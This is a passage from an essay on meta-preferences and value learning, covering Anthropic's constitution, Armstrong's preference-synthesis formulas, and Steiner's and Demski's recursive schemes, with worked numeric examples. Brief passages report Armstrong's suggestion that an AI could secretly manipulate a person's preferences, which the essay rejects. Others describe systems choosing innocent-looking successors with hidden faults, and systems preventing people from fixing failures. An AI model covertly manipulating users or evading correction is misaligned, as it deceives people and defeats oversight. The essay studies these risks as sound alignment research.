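Correcting a person's mistakes about how to get what they want is one of the less controversial conditions, because it leaves their aims alone. Almost everyone who wants a diamond would like to know which box it is in. But people sometimes prefer not to know things. Someone with a family history of an incurable disease may refuse a genetic test, and may not want an assistant to act on what they would choose if they had seen the result. Removing strong feelings, or adding empathy or patience, goes further than correcting such mistakes because it changes which considerations influence the person. A designer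 who does this needs a better justification than "this is what you would want on reflection", since the person might not accept that kind of reflection as their own.

Anyone's view of the right conditions is still open to criticism. The man at the station might make three decisions of this kind based on his tears and regret each one. He would then have a reason to change his meta-preference, and a good assistant could point out the pattern to him.

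### What Anthropic tells its models

AI companies have to give their models some working answer to all this. Anthropic describes its answer in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), a long document it uses to train its Claude models. The document asks the model to pay attention to several things at once, including the user's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards they would expect an answer to meet, their autonomy and their well-being.

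This covers most of Gabriel's list. Immediate desires are close to expressed intentions. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, so giving only one might be too literal. Final goals are the slightly deeper aims behind a request. Someone who asks the model to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should mention other bugs it finds, though it needn't fix them. When the user and the model disagree about how to do something, the document leans towards the user's decision. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way that seems unwise, the model can say so but should then try to do it their way.

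Well-being is most clearly relevant where people might rely on the model too much. Askell and colleagues accept reliance if the user "would endorse [it] on reflection". The model can simply provide code to a user who doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if the user has said that they want to improve their own skills. Askell and colleagues also say that the model should not encourage people to use it more than is good for them, and compare this with media that people return to out of compulsion.

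The model should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The document says it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users. It discusses a user who says they are a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. The model can't check the claim, and the answer could harm someone at risk. Askell and colleagues think the model should generally believe the user if nothing in the context makes the claim implausible. Safety and ethics normally come before helpfulness, so no amount of reflection by the user would justify some requests.

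Suppose the woman asks Claude to summarise a novel before her book group meets tonight, and earlier in the conversation she said she wants to read more. That remark is a reason to think she might not endorse relying on Claude this way, but the request is also plainly a decision about her own life. On a natural reading of the document, Claude should give her the summary, and could perhaps add that the book is short enough to finish at the weekend. If she replies that she only wants to get through the evening, Claude should drop the subject.

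The constitution doesn't specify how long the woman should reflect, in what mood, or how much she should know, so the model has to use the conversation and its training to estimate what she would endorse. This flexibility is useful because a fixed definition of reflection would suit some people much better than others. But it also means that the model will often use a default definition the user never chose, and a user who trusts their feelings more than their calm opinions would have to say so. The constitution also describes how Anthropic intends its models to behave, and acknowledges that they may not always do so.

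## How could meta-preferences be built into a formal model of one person's values?

Anthropic's constitution leaves the model to judge how much a wish like the woman's should count. Stuart Armstrong has tried to write an explicit rule. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) describes how an AI could turn one person's conflicting preferences, including their meta-preferences, into a single reward function.

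Armstrong wanted the rule to be adequate rather than elegant. He thought elegant theories either leave out most of what people care about, like the theory that only pleasure matters, or cover a tiny part of the problem very thoroughly. An adequate result must not lead to disaster by the person's current values. Anything the person values strongly, including at the meta-level, must also strongly influence the result unless their other values weigh strongly against it.

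### Weights and endorsements

The AI begins with statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to keep slim", and weights each by how strongly the person holds it. Given sensible normative assumptions, the AI could learn a lot about these weights from a man who sometimes eats bacon, feels sad when he gains weight and is ashamed of his lack of discipline.

The AI also estimates endorsements, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that record how far holding a preference means favouring or rejecting an outcome or another preference. In Armstrong's example, the meta-preference "short-term values are less important" has an endorsement of −1 for the preference for bacon.

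Rejecting a preference is different from having the opposite one. "I want to be thin" and "I want to be fat" are opposite preferences, and a person who says "I don't want to care about my weight" rejects both. So in Armstrong's scheme, a rejection can reduce a preference's weight to zero but can't make it negative. This suits the woman with the video app, who wishes she wanted the videos less but isn't asking the app to treat them as something she hates.

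When a reader asked why he needed both weights and endorsements, Armstrong explained the distinction but admitted that not all of his choices had deep philosophical justifications. He was relying on people's own meta-preferences to justify the result.

### Bacon or slimness?

Meta-preferences can refer to each other, so it isn't obvious which to apply first. Armstrong's solution is to put all the preferences in some order and adjust each one using those before it. The AI does this for every possible order and takes the average. Within one order, the adjusted weight A(v) of a preference v is:

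A(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ A(u) · e(u, v))

Here W(v) is preference v's own weight, the sum runs over every preference u earlier in the order, and e(u, v) is u's endorsement of v.

Suppose a man's liking for bacon has a weight of 0.6 and his wish to stay slim has a weight of 0.5. (Armstrong suggests weights from 0 to 100, but only their relative sizes matter here.) He also thinks that short-term pleasures should count for less. This meta-preference has a weight of 0.4 and an endorsement of −0.5 for the liking for bacon. In half of the possible orders it comes before the liking for bacon, whose weight falls:

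0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4

In the other half, the meta-preference comes too late to make any difference, so bacon's weight stays at 0.6. The average is 0.5, the same as the weight of slimness. But a designer might reasonably think that a meta-preference should always come first, since its purpose is to adjust the other preferences.

| Method | Bacon | Slimness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the meta-preference | 0.6 | 0.5 | Bacon |
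| Average over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Apply the meta-preference first | 0.4 | 0.5 | Slimness |

The man's preferences are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the method of synthesis. It can also depend on how a designer records the man's wish, because Armstrong also lets people reject a reward directly. If the designer recorded the wish as a rejection of the pleasure of bacon, rather than of the man's liking for it, the wish would count in full whatever the order, and slimness would win.

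The method matters less if there is a good compromise. Suppose that always eating bacon scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for slimness, never eating it scores 0 and 1, and eating it only on Sundays scores 0.4 and 0.9. If pleasure and slimness each have a weight of 0.5, eating bacon only on Sundays scores 0.65 and each extreme scores 0.5. If the weight on pleasure drops to 0.4 and the weight on slimness stays at 0.5, the compromise scores 0.61 and the best extreme still scores 0.5. Armstrong later argued that people's preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise exists. He suggested that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with violent online games.

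### Opinions the person doesn't have yet

People haven't formed opinions about many of the things an AI might do for them. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by...", but favour it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

Armstrong's AI would predict how the person's opinion might develop in different possible futures and use the average weight. It would include only futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI. Later opinions would count for slightly less. Armstrong suggests a discount of 0.1% a day, so an opinion the person would hold in 23 months would count about half as much as one they would hold today. He says the definition of undue influence is vitally important and admits he hasn't established it.

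The AI would apply the same forecast to preferences that people already have. Armstrong describes someone who sees themselves as disciplined and is determined to become slim. The AI can predict that they will find it unpleasant, give up and learn to accept their weaknesses, so it gives their wish a low weight from the start.

This is sometimes wise, but it disadvantages people whose ambitions are likely to fail. The woman may well go back to her videos within six months. If the app gave her wish less weight because it expected this, it would give her less of the help that might have kept her from going back.

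### Short questions

In 2019 Armstrong published a longer plan based on partial preferences, the small comparisons that people make within their mental models. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "that was embarrassing". People have only a few of these in mind at once, so the AI has to work out which ones a person would form if prompted.

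In *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2019), Armstrong considers short prompts, such as an email, a friend's question or something on a television in the background. The person doesn't have to answer, because only the comparison they make in their head matters. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so the AI would estimate most of the reactions.

The prompts can raise unfamiliar questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But each must be brief, and the AI must treat it as the person's first prompt in perhaps a week, because a long series of questions could change someone's views instead of revealing them. Armstrong calls this the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation, because it covers what people would think when they first met a new problem, but not what they would think if they were smarter.

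Armstrong expects the reactions to contradict each other depending on the wording and the moment, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants an apple today and believes they will want another tomorrow, but will then want an orange. It treats such cases as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

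Many meta-preferences are conditional, which causes a further difficulty. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of wanting to believe a philosophical position if someone gives a very convincing argument for it. Many people would agree with this if asked a short question, but acting on it could let in the kind of long, persuasive argument that Armstrong was trying to keep out. He therefore accepts conditional preferences only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet the condition.

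Once it has the partial preferences, the AI groups similar ones and extends each group to cover situations the person has never considered. In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins and then comes across a purple cube. The robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a separate bin for things in between. The robot's preferences about red cubes don't determine which it should do, but it might have a meta-preference that does.

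Armstrong's later work is about how to extend concepts in this way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explains that when circumstances change, an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. Someone who prefers "natural" food may care about health, tradition or pollution. These concerns could lead to different choices about healthy food made in a laboratory, and the person might have a view about which concern the AI should follow.

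### Why a higher level needn't win

The AI combines preferences by weighting them and, in most cases, adding them. It works from the top level down, so meta-preferences adjust the weights of the preferences below them before those preferences are combined. With the figures above, this method favors slimness, whereas Armstrong's 2018 method gives a tie.

Even a meta-preference that comes first can be outweighed. If the man's wish to stay slim had a weight of only 0.3, his desire for bacon would still outweigh it after falling to 0.4. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. This is closer to Watson's view than to that of Frankfurt, who wouldn't weigh a decisive second-order volition against a craving at all.

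For example, the robot's preference for a red cube being in the correct bin rather than the wrong one has a weight of 20, and its matching preference about blue eggs has a weight of 17. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that the two should be symmetrical, which moves the weights to 19 and 18. The meta-preference would need a weight of at least 1.5 to make them equal.

The robot also has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This meta-preference has a weight of 2, but it removes the entire penalty of 4.44 for each red cube that leaves the room on a conveyor belt. It acts on the weights of the preferences that produced the penalty, and those weights are only 2 and 1.

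In this case the result is an improvement, because the first synthesis had given some positions on the belt a positive value for blue eggs even though the robot dislikes every step an object takes along the belt. This happened because the robot had no preference between an egg on the belt and one elsewhere in the room. A meta-preference can therefore correct an oddity that the method itself created. The example shows that the procedure can produce an answer, but Armstrong chose the numbers and assumed that machine learning would group the robot's reactions correctly, so it doesn't show that people would like the answers the procedure produced for them.

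### Preferences about the method

The robot also has a procedural meta-preference. Its answers to some questions vary with the wording, and it wants the AI to reduce the weight of each preference by the amount the answers about it vary. Many people might want something similar, so that their inconsistent answers count for less than their consistent ones.

Armstrong's AI works out one reward function by the standard method and another by the robot's method, then combines them. The robot's method counts in proportion to the weight of the robot's meta-preference, and the standard method in proportion to a default weight that the designer chooses. If these weights are 1 and 9, the robot's method contributes a tenth of the result. A designer who chooses a large default weight could therefore accept everyone's procedural wishes and still make them almost irrelevant.

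Armstrong keeps a fixed method as the default because it guarantees that the AI reaches some result, even when meta-preferences contradict each other or change their own strength. Someone might want a simple moral system but also want to preserve every detail of what they care about. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would strengthen it. A wish for complex values is just as simple, so it could weaken itself by favouring complex preferences.

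For similar reasons, Armstrong would let people ask the AI to give simple preferences extra weight, but not to make the final result simple. *Resolving human values* shows why the second request is awkward. Some people believe the best world is the one with the greatest total happiness, and value this theory partly for its simplicity. They may strongly prefer following it completely to following it 99.99% and something else 0.01%. A method that mixes preferences will nearly always disappoint them. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, the person's preference for simple models has a weight alongside their moral theories, so it can influence the mixture without fully determining it.

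Armstrong doubted in 2018 that many people have strong intuitions about how to settle conflicts between methods of synthesis. He suspected that people with such intuitions mainly want to benefit some particular object-level preference. He is probably right about the first point, since few people have considered the question. But millions of people have used Spotify's button, which shows that many people with no theory of synthesis care about the simpler procedural question of which behaviour should count.

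A procedural wish can also make up for a person's ignorance of what they will want later. At the start of the day, Armstrong's robot doesn't mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting. But if it has fallen behind by the middle of the day, it strongly wants to catch up. The robot doesn't foresee this, but the AI can plan for it if the robot has a strong meta-preference for the AI to use the robot's later opinions. Someone organising a charity sale with a friend might also be surprised to find that they mind who raises more.

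### Preferences that refer to each other

Armstrong's 2018 rule doesn't let a preference endorse itself, but two preferences can still reject each other. Suppose someone thinks that only their spontaneous wishes should count, and in another mood thinks that only their plans should. Each view has a weight of 0.5 and endorses the other at −1. Whichever comes first in the order keeps its 0.5 and reduces the other to zero, so each ends up with 0.25 when averaged over the two possible orders.

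A reader of the post suggested adjusting the preferences repeatedly, level by level, and seeing where the weights settle. The reader noted that they might never settle, and in this case they don't. At the first step, each view reduces the other's weight to zero. At the next, neither has any weight to reject the other, so both return to 0.5 and the cycle repeats. Averaging does give an answer, but it oddly treats someone as half-believing two things when they fully believe each at different times. In 2019 Armstrong avoided the problem by allowing meta-preferences to refer only to preferences at lower levels, which leaves no place for this person's two views.

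People may also want to agree with the AI's account of what they value. Suppose the AI predicts that in a year someone will give reading a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, so it uses the average, 5. The person will then disagree with the AI either way. If they have a meta-preference for agreeing with it, the AI has a reason to push them towards 5, which they might well find objectionable.

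The opposite wish, which Armstrong discusses under the heading "You're not the boss of me!", is probably more common. If an AI announced what someone really wanted, many people would insist on principle that they wanted something else. No answer could satisfy a preference for rejecting whatever the AI says. In 2018, Armstrong wasn't sure that this was much of a problem. If a person would object equally to every answer, the AI can ignore the objection when choosing between them, and if they would object to some answers more than others, it can weigh the objection as one more preference.

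This reply works if the person only dislikes hearing the answer from a machine, but not if they object because the machine decided without them. In his 2019 plan, Armstrong describes the objection as being to how the result was imposed, and suggests that the AI could produce a first version and refine it with the person. This might be enough for someone like the woman, who could reject a description of herself as a lover of comedy and then accept almost the same description after correcting two details.

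But Armstrong also suggested that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. One reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and want to rebel even more. The reader would rather let them change the result, and perhaps learn from their mistakes. This seems right, because someone who doesn't want a machine to tell them what they want probably wouldn't prefer to have it secretly change their preferences.

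### Steiner's loop

Steiner liked Armstrong's plan more than most, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* he worried that it had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers had spent years designing features by hand, then got better results from much larger models with far fewer of them. Steiner also distrusted what people say about how an AI should reason about their preferences, because following it would often be disastrous. Armstrong's plan depends on such opinions and collects them through separate short prompts, so people never have to make their answers consistent with each other.

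In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), Steiner sketches an AI that learns how people want it to model them. He assumes unlimited computing power to concentrate on problems that faster computers wouldn't solve.

The AI begins by producing a huge variety of models that predict what happens in the world, each of which includes a hypothesis about what a person values. One model might combine the prediction that Steiner will eat, take the bus and then go dancing with the explanation that he likes dancing. The AI scores the models by starting rules, which might reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. People could also label some examples as good, such as a recording of Steiner dancing, and the AI would raise the score of models that fit those labels. It would then use the best models to judge possible plans, and be cautious about plans for which the models' ratings differ.

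Next, the AI looks for preferences about the modelling itself. Suppose the models predict a smoker's behaviour well by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but he wants anyone who models him to treat his smoking as an addiction rather than a true preference. The AI changes its scoring rules so that models that treat cigarettes as something he values score a little lower, then runs the whole process again.

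In Armstrong's scheme, the designer's default method keeps a fixed weight. Steiner's starting rules could instead lose influence with every pass, which gives people's procedural meta-preferences much more power. But the starting rules still affect which meta-preferences the AI finds first. If they reward only accurate prediction, the AI may conclude that the smoker's complaints about smoking are just something he tends to say after buying a packet.

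The process might also take the smoker far from where he started. On the second pass, the AI might infer that he distrusts his fondness for beer, and on the third that he distrusts strong pleasures in general. Each step would be small and would follow a wish the current model attributed to him, but he might not recognise the person at the end. In the talk about smokers, Steiner compares this kind of change to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, representing someone recognisably like the original person but perhaps more consistent. Or it may run to the ocean, where many very different people would end up in the same dull state.

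Steiner adds that real people sometimes change in sudden jumps, which makes it harder to say how much change is too much. One large change that the smoker chose for himself might be more acceptable than fifty small ones he never noticed.

Steiner uses the word "miracles" for the parts of the 2022 sketch that nobody knows how to carry out. He doesn't know which judgments about bias should go into the starting rules, or how to turn a higher-order preference into a change in the rules. Armstrong dealt with the same problems by making somewhat arbitrary choices, which gives designers something definite to criticise. Steiner's approach avoids making some of those choices permanent.

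### Terrible meta-preferences

In an online discussion with Armstrong, one critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. The critic took seriously the possibility of moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone wants. On that view, if people's meta-preferences lead them to different values, they can't all be right, and Armstrong's method would make some of their mistakes permanent. The critic would worry less about using it on a philosopher such as William MacAskill, who thinks carefully about how to form moral opinions.

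Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. This would help Huckleberry Finn. Suppose his sympathy for Jim has a weight of 0.5 and his sense of duty to Jim's owner has a weight of 0.4. He also has a meta-preference that he shouldn't give in to sympathy. It has a weight of 0.6, and its endorsement of his sympathy is −0.5. If the AI applies the meta-preference first, his sympathy falls to 0.2 and he turns Jim in. To prevent this, the AI would have to cut the meta-preference's weight below 0.2.

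The method includes no instruction to do this, though. Someone has to judge that Huck's conscience is worse than his feelings. A general rule of trusting feelings over meta-preferences wouldn't help either, because some people's meta-preferences are better than their feelings. For example, a man may enjoy humiliating his colleagues but sincerely wish he didn't. Giving his meta-preferences less weight would protect his cruelty and weaken his best reason for giving it up.

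Armstrong can deal with some bad preferences more easily because they depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to protect trees because they believe that trees can think, the AI can treat this as a wish to protect trees if trees can think. *Being wrong in ethics* discusses a believer who longs to praise God in heaven. Assuming, as Armstrong does, that God doesn't exist, it calls this preference factually wrong and suggests breaking it down into simpler parts. A meta-preference can also rest on a factual mistake. If the woman wants to watch fewer videos only because she wrongly believes that they are damaging her eyesight, the AI could take that into account.

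Huck's case is harder because he could know every relevant fact about Jim and still think that helping him was stealing. Armstrong accepts that the result for a selfish or bigoted person will be selfish or bigoted. He would remove the wish to harm others at a later stage, when the AI combines different people's preferences.

Armstrong thinks people can include moral realism among their conditional meta-preferences, for example by wanting to follow the true morality if there is one. When a reader asked about this, Armstrong said that such a wish would play a large part in the synthesis without dominating it, because it wouldn't be overwhelmingly stronger than everything else the reader cared about. This won't satisfy convinced realists, who think the weight given to the true morality shouldn't depend on how much they care about it.

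In his 2019 plan, Armstrong also distinguishes the designers' meta-preferences from those of the person whose values the AI is working out. He advises designers either to let the person's meta-preferences change the method or to be aware that they are overriding them. He thinks overriding them may be unavoidable, since most people haven't thought deeply about how to combine their preferences. A designer who reduced the weight of Huck's conscience would be overriding him. That would be the right decision, but it would rest on the designer's own view of slavery, not on anything in the formula.

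## Where does the series of higher-order preferences stop?

A designer who decides how much Huck's conscience should count is using a method, and people can have preferences about that method too. Suppose the designers of the video app want to know whether to go by the woman's habits or her considered opinions. When they ask her at midnight, she says to go by what she watches, but the next morning she says the opposite. To choose between her answers, they need to know whether to trust her at midnight or in the morning, which is much the same question they started with. They could ask her that too, but her answer might again depend on when they asked.

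A system must already use some procedure to learn which procedure a person wants. This regress differs from the one Watson raised against Frankfurt, which was about why higher desires should have more authority than lower ones. Even if everyone agreed that the woman's highest-level preference should take priority, the app would still need a way to find out what it was.

### Stopping after a few levels

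For most people, the series stops after a few levels. The woman has a preference between clips and novels, and a view about whether her midnight viewing should count. She may also think the app should believe what she says about this in the morning over what she says at night. If pressed, she might add that it should wait a week before acting on any change of mind. A system could therefore model these four levels as accurately as possible and stop there.

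Steiner considers this answer but worries that it makes perfect imitation of people the goal. A system that exactly copied people's thoughts about their preferences would also copy their oversights. Another difficulty is that opinions tend to be vaguest at the top level. If the woman is inconsistent about how long the app should wait, she has no further opinion to settle the matter, so the designers have to decide for her.

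Armstrong's default method settles such cases in advance. Its obvious drawback is that it doesn't come from the preferences of the person it affects.

### A method that would choose itself

Designers could look for a fixed point instead of choosing the method in advance. A fixed point is a procedure that selects itself when they use it to ask which procedure to use. Voting rules can have a similar property when people vote on the rules. Let x be the weight the app gives to the woman's reflective judgement, and 1 − x the weight it gives to her habits. When the app asks her about this weight, it uses x to interpret her response. Call the weight she seems to ask for f(x).

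Suppose that f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5x. If the app starts by going entirely by her habits, x is 0 and she seems to ask for 0.4. The app adopts 0.4 and consults her again, which gives 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75. If it starts by going entirely by her reflective judgement, x is 1 and the answers are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. Both series approach 0.8, the only weight for which f(x) = x. Each round halves the remaining distance, so the designers' first guess soon has little effect on the result.

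These numbers are invented, and other equally simple ones give very different results:

| What she seems to ask for | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.5x | 0.5, 0.65, 0.725, approaching 0.8 | 0.7, 0.75, 0.775, approaching 0.8 |
| x | Stays at 0.2 | Stays at 0.6 |
| 2x − 0.5, kept between 0 and 1 | 0, and stays there | 0.7, 0.9, 1, and stays there |
| 1 − x | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, without end | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, without end |

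If f(x) = x, every method selects itself when used to infer which method a person prefers, so the result depends entirely on the starting method. This could easily happen. An app that goes by habits may find that a user never changes her settings and infer that she is content with that method. An app that goes by considered opinions will ask her, and she may well say that her considered opinions are what matter.

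With 2x − 0.5, each consultation moves the weight further from 0.5, in the direction of the designers' first guess. A guess slightly above 0.5 eventually leads the app to ignore her habits, and one slightly below leads it to ignore her reflective judgement. With 1 − x, she always wants more weight on whichever of the two currently has less, perhaps because she notices only the current method's faults. She would keep a weight of 0.5, but repeated asking never reaches it from any other starting weight.

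Repeated asking is sure to reach a single answer if any change in the method changes what she asks for by at most a fixed fraction below 1, such as half, of that change. Designers could check whether the answers converge by starting from several weights. If they all lead to 0.8, the designers don't need to justify where they start. If they lead to different answers, asking about higher levels won't help, and the designers need some other justification for their starting point. Even agreement wouldn't prove that 0.8 was right, since a woman whose upbringing had taught her to distrust every impulse might lead the app to 1 from any starting weight.

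A default can resolve the awkward cases, but it may have more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose f(x) = x, and the designers promise her a tenth of the influence. They set each new weight to nine tenths of a default of 0.5 plus one tenth of what she asks for, or 0.45 + 0.1x. Repeated asking then leads to 0.5 from any starting weight, so the default alone determines the result. Armstrong avoids this by mixing the two methods only once.

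Steiner distinguishes two ways of thinking about the levels. On the "generator" view, each level produces the one below it. Since the same mind works out all the levels, a system can look for a point where that mind approves of its own way of working them out, preferably one that agrees with ordinary human judgement in easy cases. On the "patch" view, which Steiner prefers, the object-level preferences come first and each higher level corrects them. If the corrections shrink quickly, the system can ignore all but the first few. When f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5x and the app starts from 0, the first four corrections are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They add up to 0.75, which is probably close enough to the limit of 0.8 for choosing videos.

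Patches can be of different kinds. The app could combine a statistical model of the woman's tastes with a list of her instructions and a rough idea of what people tend to regret. Steiner suggests that a designer might get a patch from a language model by asking what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. The model would draw on existing ideas of self-improvement, much as we do when we ask ourselves what a better person would do, instead of simulating years of reflection. This takes little computation, but it may give the woman a conventional idea of a better person, who reads more novels whether or not she would. Corrections also aren't guaranteed to shrink. With 2x − 0.5 and a start of 0.6, the second correction is twice as large as the first.

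### Learning at every level

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wants a single system that can learn at every level and accept correction at any of them, with no method fixed at any level. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) describes how designers keep adding levels. They can't write down what people value, so they build a system to learn it. They don't know exactly how it should learn, so they have it learn how to learn. Each step gains something but leaves them with something new to specify.

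Demski thinks that a machine could learn what people want in a way similar to how children learn a language, without ever having a perfect standard to copy. The speech children hear contains mistakes, nobody can tell them all the rules, and even fluent adults sometimes misjudge a sentence. Children still learn to tell correct usage from incorrect, although no single source of evidence defines the difference.

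This means people must be able to give feedback they aren't certain of. Suppose the app puts the probability that the woman really prefers clips to talks at 50%. She says she doesn't, and the app assumes she is four times as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false. The probability falls to 20%. If months of daytime viewing then favour a preference for clips by 8 to 1, it rises to 67%. Had the app treated her remark as certain, no later evidence could have changed the probability.

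The system should also be able to reinterpret what people tell it. It might learn that someone's feedback is less reliable just before lunch, or that by "weird" they sometimes mean "unusual" and sometimes mean "bad". When the woman asks the system to ignore her midnight viewing, she is asking it to reinterpret evidence in this way. But if the system has to learn what feedback means, designers can't write a fixed formula for how well it is doing.

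Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) adds that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. If it is wrong to wear the woman down until she watches a clip, it is presumably also wrong to wear her down until she changes a setting or agrees to a new way of choosing settings.

Finally, people should be able to judge both a system's answers and how it reaches them. Suppose the app recommends an excellent talk because it has read the woman's messages to a friend. She may be delighted with the talk but object to how the app found it, and she can't express that objection by rating the talk. If a second component supervised how the first one reasons, the second would itself be unsupervised, and adding a third would leave the same problem. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach every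 part of the system, including the parts that handle feedback.

Standard methods of learning from probabilities don't do this well. Suppose the app has three theories of how to serve the woman. Two are nearly identical, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, and both recommend encouraging her to stay up late. The third is harmless and has a probability of 20%. A supervisor rejects the first. The other two must then add up to 100%, so the harmless theory rises to 40%, but the near-copy of the rejected theory rises to 60%. We want the near-copy to become less probable, because the supervisor's objection applies to it too. Otherwise the supervisor has to find and reject every bad theory by hand.

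A system that did generalise from such objections would need theories about which theories to trust. How much it trusted a theory could then depend partly on that same theory, and a new observation could change its trust in all of them at once in ways that are hard to calculate. Demski didn't expect this problem alone to take years to solve, but he thought finding a solution that also met his other requirements would be harder.

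### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a design to show that the requirements might be compatible. It uses quantilizers, programs that pick at random from the best-scoring few per cent of a set of fairly safe options, rather than always picking the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage if the scoring rule is wrong. If 1 in 10,000 options would be catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100.

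A quantilizer needs a scoring rule and a set of options, and in Demski's design both come from earlier quantilizers. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), the options are whole question-answering systems. People supply the first scoring rule and the first set of systems. The quantilizer picks some of these systems, then gets a better scoring rule from one and a better set of systems from another. It repeats this until another round changes nothing, which is again a fixed point.

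His first version had failed two of his own tests. It had no way to reinterpret feedback, and people could judge the systems in the first round only by their later effects. Harmful systems could have picked innocent-looking successors with hidden faults and then dropped out, leaving nothing for anyone to object to.

In the second version, the first round takes people's feedback literally and later rounds can interpret it more freely. This way people always have some influence on the result, and later systems can still work out that "weird" meant "bad". But this works as intended only if all the feedback is available before the first round. In practice, people would add feedback after seeing what the system did, and by then a half-finished system might be confident enough in its own view to disregard the new feedback.

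Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, partly because the risks add up over successive rounds. If each round has a risk of at most 1%, the total risk could reach about 10% over ten rounds, and over a hundred rounds there is no useful limit. Halving the maximum risk each round would keep the total below 2%, and Demski suggests a requirement of that kind in a comment. But the systems from earlier rounds would have to estimate the risk, so one bad estimate could undermine all the rounds after it.

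The process can also drift, because a bad scoring rule tends to select a bad system, which then supplies a worse rule. Demski thinks many other sets of values are as consistent as ours, and as stable once a system has adopted them. The first candidates would therefore have to be very good already, so the designers would still have to solve much of the original problem.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, raises a similar worry about any system that examines itself. Its conclusions depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and different systems may not reach the same ones. The review also questions the comparison with language, because good usage differs between a news report and a novel, so there may be no single standard to learn. The lack of a single standard would matter less for the woman, who might reasonably want the app to interpret her differently at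 lunch and at midnight.

### Is a good-enough method enough?

Rohin Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at very high levels. When we think abstractly, we often miss things that would be obvious in a particular case. One of the gambling experiments supports this, since about half its participants accepted the opposite of a sensible rule.

Demski replied that his system could use feedback at any level but wouldn't require it. In the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked whether Demski would be content with a system that stopped at the fifth level if people could say nothing useful from the sixth level upwards. Demski said not necessarily, because he wanted the system to infer what people would say if they could keep more levels in mind. He admitted that if people become muddled at high levels, the most obvious way to extend the pattern of their answers is to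 predict more muddle. The system would have to learn that people regard this muddle as a weakness, which is another meta-preference.

Shah also thought a method could be good enough without being exactly right. The Boltzmann model of noisy choice is crude, but Shah suspected it succeeds mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. Demski answered that a very capable system using this model would have to conclude that people's most probable action was the best one. That conclusion is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than good choices. If the woman is right about herself, her late-night choices are an example, since she chose clips 180 times out of 200.

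Shah replied that a model can learn something better than the rule its trainers use. A language model might learn to interpret instructions sensibly even if its training relied on the Boltzmann model, and then do the same at every level, as people do. The reply has held up fairly well, since companies still train chatbots with a version of the Boltzmann model and the chatbots usually interpret people correctly.

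More generally, Shah thought it would be enough to notice when a method was failing, repair it and continue, so we don't need a method that would work for a system of any ability. For instance, a system could default to some safe behaviour in any situation not on an approved list, and people could lengthen the list over time. Demski worried that a system only slightly more capable than any human could still do a lot of harm with slightly wrong values, partly by influencing how people's own values developed.

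Shah is surely right about a video app, because the woman can complain about a bad week of recommendations and the designers can change the method. But as Shah accepted, this requires that people notice the failure and that the system let them fix it. Demski's case is stronger for systems that could prevent people from doing either.

### Two theorems about endless levels

Mathematical work on decisions shows that an endless series of levels can sometimes lead to a definite answer. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from a problem with how economists sometimes explain imperfect choices. They say that thinking takes effort, so people choose the best way to decide given that effort. But if finding the best action is too hard, finding the best way to decide may be too hard as well.

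Suppose someone can take either $100 or a prize that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. They know this rule but not whether the number is prime. They could guess, try to calculate the answer, or buy a book about testing for primes, and they may be unsure which of these is worth the trouble. Each doubt suggests new options, which raise further doubts.

Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the person's doubts about it. Adding levels one, two, three and so on generally doesn't produce such a set, because there are still new plans that draw on every one of those levels. Lipman proves that the set eventually stops growing if the count continues beyond the ordinary numbers, into what mathematicians call transfinite numbers.

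The conditions are mild. Adding options must not change how the person sees the options they already had, and there must be a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single calculation can draw on. The ordinary numbers are enough if that limit is finite, each calculation has finitely many possible results, and the number of steps is limited.

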